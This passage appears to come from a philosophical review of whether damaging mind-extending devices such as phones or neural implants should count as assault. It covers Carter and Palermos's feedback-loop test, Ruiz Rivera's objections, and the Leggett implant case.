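Carter and Palermos support the first step with an English legal precedent under which bodily injury includes injury to the parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". That wording describes the parts by what they do, but the judges were talking about organs, nerves and the brain, so applying it to a laptop is a stretch. The second step is the extended mind thesis. Carter and Palermos don't try to prove it, but argue that anyone who accepts it should change their view of assault too.

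They also replace the trust and glue conditions with a different test. A device is part of someone's thinking if the two continuously affect each other through feedback loops, so that their contributions can't be neatly separated. Paper used to work through a difficult calculation passes the test, because each line the person writes affects what they think next. A SIM card that stores phone numbers fails, because the person just looks them up.

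This test gives some odd results. Carter and Palermos open their argument by asking how readers would feel if somebody scrambled their appointments, photos and contacts, but by their own test the stored contacts are not part of the reader's mind. A recommendation feed might pass, because the feed and its user constantly respond to each other. Ruiz Rivera (2026) argues in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* that Carter and Palermos's account is open to the problem of cognitive bloat. To deal with manipulative devices, Cassinadri would have the law protect the biological person first, and a device that worked against that person would lose its claim to protection.

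Ruiz Rivera's main objection is that calling the damage an assault adds nothing. Either it is a new name for the same wrong, or it assumes that people have stronger moral protection against assault than against property damage, which he thinks is a mistake. Ordinary cases support him, since a shove is an assault but burning down someone's house is much worse. A court could severely punish someone for wiping Cloud-Otto's phone because of the harm it did him, without deciding whether the phone was part of his mind. *Riley* shows that privacy law can also give strong protection without settling that question.

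Property rights give less protection to a person who depends on a device but doesn't control it. A phone's owner can usually rely on them, but Leggett wanted to buy her implant and couldn't. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) asks whether manufacturers should keep their rights over a device once it has become part of somebody's body. Chatterjee, in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, would treat interference with mind-extending objects, whoever made them, as a violation of the body, like battery or false imprisonment.

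Leggett's case doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis, however. Tubig and Gilbert argue that patients have a strong moral claim to keep implants that "support or constitute" their identity or autonomy, so her claim would hold even if the device only supported her mind and wasn't part of it. A right against assault could have stopped surgeons from removing the implant against her will, but it wouldn't have obliged anyone to replace the battery, which was what she needed.
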